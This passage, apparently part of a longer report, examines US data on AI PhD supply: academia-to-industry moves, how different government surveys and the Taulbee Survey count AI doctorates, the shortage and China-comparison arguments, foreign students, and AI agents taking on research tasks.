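In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed a much larger sample of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by linking publication records to US Census job records. The yearly rate of moves from academia to industry rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among researchers under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of those who moved were still in industry within five years of leaving academia.

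The study also points to pay as a likely motive. By 2021 the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers earned about $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 64 percent fewer papers than expected from the record of similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. If that holds for the professors whom companies hire, the field loses most of the papers they would have published.

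But Akcigit and colleagues count anyone as a researcher from their first paper onwards, and their sample includes doctoral students with paid university jobs as well as professors. They therefore count a student who publishes, graduates and joins a company as leaving academia, while the Taulbee Survey would record the same event as a first job. Some of the rise from 2.2 to 3.4 percent could reflect the growing number of AI PhDs entering industry. Gofman and Jin's smaller study avoids this problem because it includes only tenured and tenure-track professors.

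Their data end in 2018, and Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021. Neither study covers the years after ChatGPT's release, when competition for AI researchers may have changed how often professors leave.

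## Other degree records and arguments about the supply of AI researchers

Counts of new AI PhDs in 2024 based on US government records can range from 295 to about 6,000, compared with 545 in the Taulbee Survey. The counts differ mostly because the records define AI differently, so an argument about the supply of AI researchers can depend heavily on which record it uses.

### Sorting degrees by programme

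Every college and university in the federal student aid programmes must report how many degrees it awarded in each field to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) through the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS). According to NCES's *Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS)*, gaps in coverage are probably minimal.

Institutions give every degree programme a six-digit code. Codes that start with 11 cover computer and information sciences, and 11.0102 is AI. The code describes the programme, not the thesis topic, so a student who writes about neural networks in a computer science programme counts under computer science.

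According to Stanford HAI, very few schools use the AI code, and the rest put their AI students under 11.0101, the code for general computing programmes. Stanford HAI dates the AI code to 2016, but NCES listed it as new in the 2000 edition of the classification, so schools have had plenty of time to adopt it. Data USA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page built on federal data, shows that Carnegie Mellon University awarded the most AI degrees in 2024, with only 234.

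In its *AI Talent Report* (January 2025), the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) used a much wider definition, judging 154 of the 2,320 fields in IPEDS relevant to AI, 51 for software and 103 for hardware. The software group includes AI, computer science, statistics and data science, as well as game programming, linguistics and topology, but not human-computer interaction or computer security. Computer engineering is in the hardware group, along with mechanical engineering, much of physics, and welding technology.

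CEA cast the net this widely because a count of degrees with AI in the name would understate the supply. Only 205 people earned PhDs in "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, and many of the 1,484 who earned them in "Computer science" could also work for an AI company. (Both numbers come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a separate government survey, not from IPEDS.)

The list is reasonable for counting people who could move into AI, but it is too broad for counting AI researchers. Stanford HAI applied it to 2024 and found about 6,030 AI-software PhDs and 9,550 AI-hardware PhDs in the United States. The software figure is eleven times the Taulbee AI/ML count, even though the Taulbee Survey also covers Canada. US universities awarded about 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics that year, so roughly a third of the 6,030 are probably mathematicians and statisticians.

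### Asking the graduates

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, surveys graduates directly in its Survey of Earned Doctorates. Universities pass the link to everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* reports a response rate of 91.5 percent for 2024. For graduates who didn't respond, NCSES takes their fields from university records, so its totals include them. The 2024 results cover the same twelve months as the 2024 Taulbee Survey.

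Since 2021, graduates have chosen from more than 1,650 fields, which NCSES combines into 309 for publication. Two of the published fields are close to the Taulbee AI/ML specialty. The counts below come from NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*.

| Field of doctorate | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 167 | 205 | 211 | 295 |
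| Data mining and machine learning | – | 259 | 234 | 220 |
| Both | – | 464 | 445 | 515 |
| Computer science | 1,545 | 1,485 | 1,605 | 1,772 |
| All computer and information sciences | 2,194 | 2,188 | 2,296 | 2,595 |

"Artificial intelligence" grew 44 percent between 2022 and 2024, but the two fields together grew 11 percent. Some graduates may have chosen a different label for the same kind of work.

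The 2024 total of 515 is close to the Taulbee count of 545 mostly by chance. Another 1,772 graduates chose plain "Computer science", and many of them must have worked on AI. Data mining and machine learning is classified under interdisciplinary sciences, and some of its graduates probably come from departments outside the Taulbee Survey.

### How many doctorates the Taulbee Survey misses

The government survey is more useful for checking the Taulbee total. The 2024 Taulbee total was 2,236 without its 116 Canadian doctorates. The comparison depends on which fields in the government survey count as computing.

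| Fields in the Survey of Earned Doctorates, 2024 | Doctorates | Taulbee coverage | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences, computer engineering | 2,847 | 79% | 611 |
| The same, plus interdisciplinary computer sciences | 3,396 | 66% | 1,160 |
| The same, plus data mining and machine learning | 3,616 | 62% | 1,380 |

The top row is too narrow because it omits 218 graduates in "computer science and engineering", who clearly belong in the count. The other two rows are probably too broad, since they include some electrical engineers whom departments are supposed to leave out of the Taulbee Survey. A reasonable guess is that the survey misses between a quarter and a third of US computing doctorates.

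The survey covers a larger share of US doctorates than its response rate would suggest. Only 146 of the 278 US units on its mailing list (53 percent) answered in 2024, so the units that did not answer must award fewer doctorates on average than those that did.

In the Taulbee results, 30.2 percent of graduates with a known specialty worked on AI. If the same share held for the missing graduates, the totals in the table imply roughly 860 to 1,090 new AI PhDs in the United States in 2024. These estimates may be too high, because the departments that answer the survey are larger and may do more AI research than the rest. Even the top of the range is less than a fifth of the 6,030 AI-software PhDs.

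### The shortage argument

CEA's *AI Talent Report* argued that the supply of AI talent appears to be growing more slowly than demand. Job postings for AI-software positions grew by an average of 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, while AI-software PhDs grew by 2.9 percent a year.

Both growth rates probably exaggerate the gap. CEA also reported that postings requiring AI skills rose 257 percent from 2015 to 2023, or about 17 percent a year. Growth of 31.7 percent a year would have multiplied postings almost sevenfold by 2022, so they would have had to fall by nearly half in 2023. Postings may have fallen sharply that year, or the 31.7 percent may be a simple average of uneven yearly changes, which overstates growth. On the supply side, the 2.9 percent includes topologists and linguists, while the Taulbee AI/ML count grew about 8 percent a year between 2011 and 2024.

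Most of the postings may not be for people with doctorates, so the gap between 17 and 8 percent may matter less than it appears to. CEA acknowledged that it could not separate postings by degree level. Many employers that need people to build products with machine learning can hire those with master's degrees, and Stanford HAI found that the number of AI-software master's graduates rose 82 percent between 2022 and 2024, to about 95,000.

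The best reply comes from the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), in which an expert committee examined all computing doctorates. The committee concluded that supply was largely keeping pace with demand for research faculty at leading universities and for researchers in industry. It found the unmet demand was for faculty at universities that mainly teach and for people to fill national security jobs in government and industry. The committee relied partly on testimony because no data measure the shortfall directly, and its members disagreed about how well supply was meeting demand.

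Pay probably explains some of this pattern. The National Academies put the median salary for computing research jobs in 2023 at $170,000 in industry, $130,000 in government and $110,000 for nine months in academia. Training more PhDs would not necessarily fill the lower-paid jobs, since many of the extra graduates would also go to companies. The committee also warned that expanding too quickly could leave graduates with lower salaries and more time as postdocs. The case for a general shortage of AI PhDs is therefore weak, though there is a fairly good case for a shortage in particular jobs.

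### The comparison with China

CEA reported as a main finding that the number of AI-relevant PhDs is growing faster in China than in the United States. But China publishes its graduate numbers only under broad headings such as "science" and "engineering", so CEA could not apply the list of 154 fields there and instead compared all science and engineering doctorates. China awarded 65 percent more of these than the United States in 2018 and 99 percent more in 2022.

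CEA tested this substitute on US data and found that about a third of science and engineering graduates were in fields it considered irrelevant to AI. Even the fields it considered relevant are broad. The 515 US graduates in AI, data mining and machine learning in 2024 were equal to 2.5 percent of the roughly 20,500 doctorates in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences. China's AI doctorates could therefore have grown much faster or slower than its science and engineering total without visibly changing that total.

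Data on leading researchers are better evidence that the US lead is shrinking. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of people with papers at NeurIPS, a prestigious machine learning conference. CEA used these data to report that the share of top AI researchers employed by US companies fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11 to 28 percent.

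These figures show where people work, not where they trained. For training, CEA estimated that US doctoral programmes had produced about 1.9 times as many top AI researchers as Chinese programmes. It worked backwards from the researchers in China:

- Of every 100 top researchers working in China, about 75 had Chinese PhDs. Since 90.7 percent of those with Chinese PhDs stayed in China, there must be about 83 of them worldwide.
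- About 11 of the 100 had US PhDs. Since only 6.7 percent of those with US PhDs worked in China, there must be about 160 of them worldwide.

The second step divides by a small percentage, so a small change in that percentage changes the result a lot. If 8 percent of the US-trained researchers worked in China instead of 6.7 percent, the ratio would be 1.6. The data are also from 2022, and the trend in employment favoured China. The United States may well be losing ground, but the doctorate counts don't show it.

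### Dependence on foreign students

Many people who earn US doctorates are not American, and CEA argued that the country therefore loses AI talent because of immigration obstacles. CEA found that non-citizens earned 59 percent of AI-relevant PhDs in 2022, although it wrote "nearly half" in its summary. Over half of the foreign AI PhDs who had left the United States gave immigration problems as one of their reasons.

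Siek and Batten reported that nonresidents earned 64.3 percent of all computing doctorates in the 2024 Taulbee Survey. Their total leaves out 106 US residents of unknown ethnicity, and including them lowers the share to 61 percent. The share was also 61 percent in the government survey, among computer and information sciences graduates whose citizenship is known. In the 2025 Taulbee results it was about 64 percent, but departments did not report the residency status of 424 of the 2,198 graduates.

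AI seems to depend on foreign students somewhat more than the rest of computing does. According to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity*, temporary visa holders earned 64 percent of the 2024 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 70 percent of those in data mining and machine learning, compared with 58 percent in computer and information sciences as a whole. These percentages include graduates of unknown citizenship in the denominator.

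The Computing Research Association found that 93 percent of new computing PhDs from US units whose location was known took their first job in the United States in 2025. This figure covers all specialties and includes both Americans and foreigners. Even if everyone who left was foreign, close to 90 percent of the foreign graduates with a known location would have stayed in the country.

However, departments did not know where 621 of the 2,093 graduates had gone, and they may lose touch more easily with people who go abroad. Data on first jobs also don't capture later moves abroad. In the NeurIPS data, about 80 percent of top AI researchers with US doctorates were working in the United States, a figure that again includes Americans.

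The supply of AI researchers would not necessarily collapse if fewer foreigners came. The National Academies found that doctoral programmes had more qualified applicants than they could fund and supervise, so Americans could take some of the places. According to the Computing Research Association, departments received 10,817 domestic applications and made 1,710 domestic offers in 2025. The number of Americans available is much smaller than the difference between those figures, because one person often applies to several departments and some of those rejected were surely not strong enough. Replacing a modest number of the foreign students still seems feasible, though replacing most of them would be hard.

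CEA wanted easier immigration, while the National Academies committee thought that visa limits and citizenship rules for government jobs made it important to train more Americans. A country could do both, but only training more Americans would help fill jobs that require citizenship.

### From admission to degree

Changes in admissions take years to show up in degree counts. According to the National Academies, the median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate in computer and information sciences was 7 years in 2023, down from 7.8 in 2018. That can include time spent on a master's degree, and the National Academies committee expected students admitted in 2024 to finish around 2029 or 2030.

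The number of new computer science doctoral students in the Computing Research Association's matched cohort fell 15 percent in 2025, to 1,446, in the same year that the cohort's PhD output reached a record. The association expects the smaller intake to reduce PhD numbers in the early 2030s.

Output may rise a little further before then. The association suggested that the 2025 record could be at or near the peak, but intake peaked at 1,714 in 2021, and many of those students would normally finish between 2026 and 2028. Total enrollment in the cohort was also a record 10,056 in 2025. Departments that made a forecast expected to award an average of 23.3 doctorates each in the following year, compared with about 20 in 2025, although they may be too optimistic.

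International applications to the cohort rose 88 percent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones rose 44 percent, so lack of interest does not explain the smaller intake. Funding, visas and the number of available supervisors are likelier causes. The Computing Research Association also found that the number of tenure-track faculty fell at every rank in 2025, including by 6.6 percent among assistant professors.

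None of these admissions figures separates AI from other specialties. A 15 percent smaller class would produce as many AI doctorates if AI's share of computing doctorates rose from 23.2 percent in 2024 to about 27 percent, which is quite possible given how fast the share has grown.

### Doctorates as a measure of research capacity

The number of new AI PhDs does not fully measure a country's capacity for AI research. It leaves out researchers without a doctorate, and CEA noted that OpenAI had hired some researchers straight from high school. It also leaves out people who move into AI from physics or mathematics after graduating. If companies hire more people from these two groups, research capacity could grow while the number of AI doctorates stays flat.

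AI agents now do part of the research too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI examined research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that its agents had completed unaided 46 percent of the tasks they were given in October, up from 23 percent in March. It put the agents' success rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models.

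The agents did not complete the other 54 percent of those tasks alone, so a company still needs people to choose problems, check results and finish what the agents cannot. Doctoral training remains good preparation for that work. But the number of people is becoming a worse guide to the amount of research. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be about $600,000, three and a half times the $170,000 median industry salary for computing research jobs in 2023. In a PhD count, that researcher has the same weight as one at a university with hardly any budget for AI agents.
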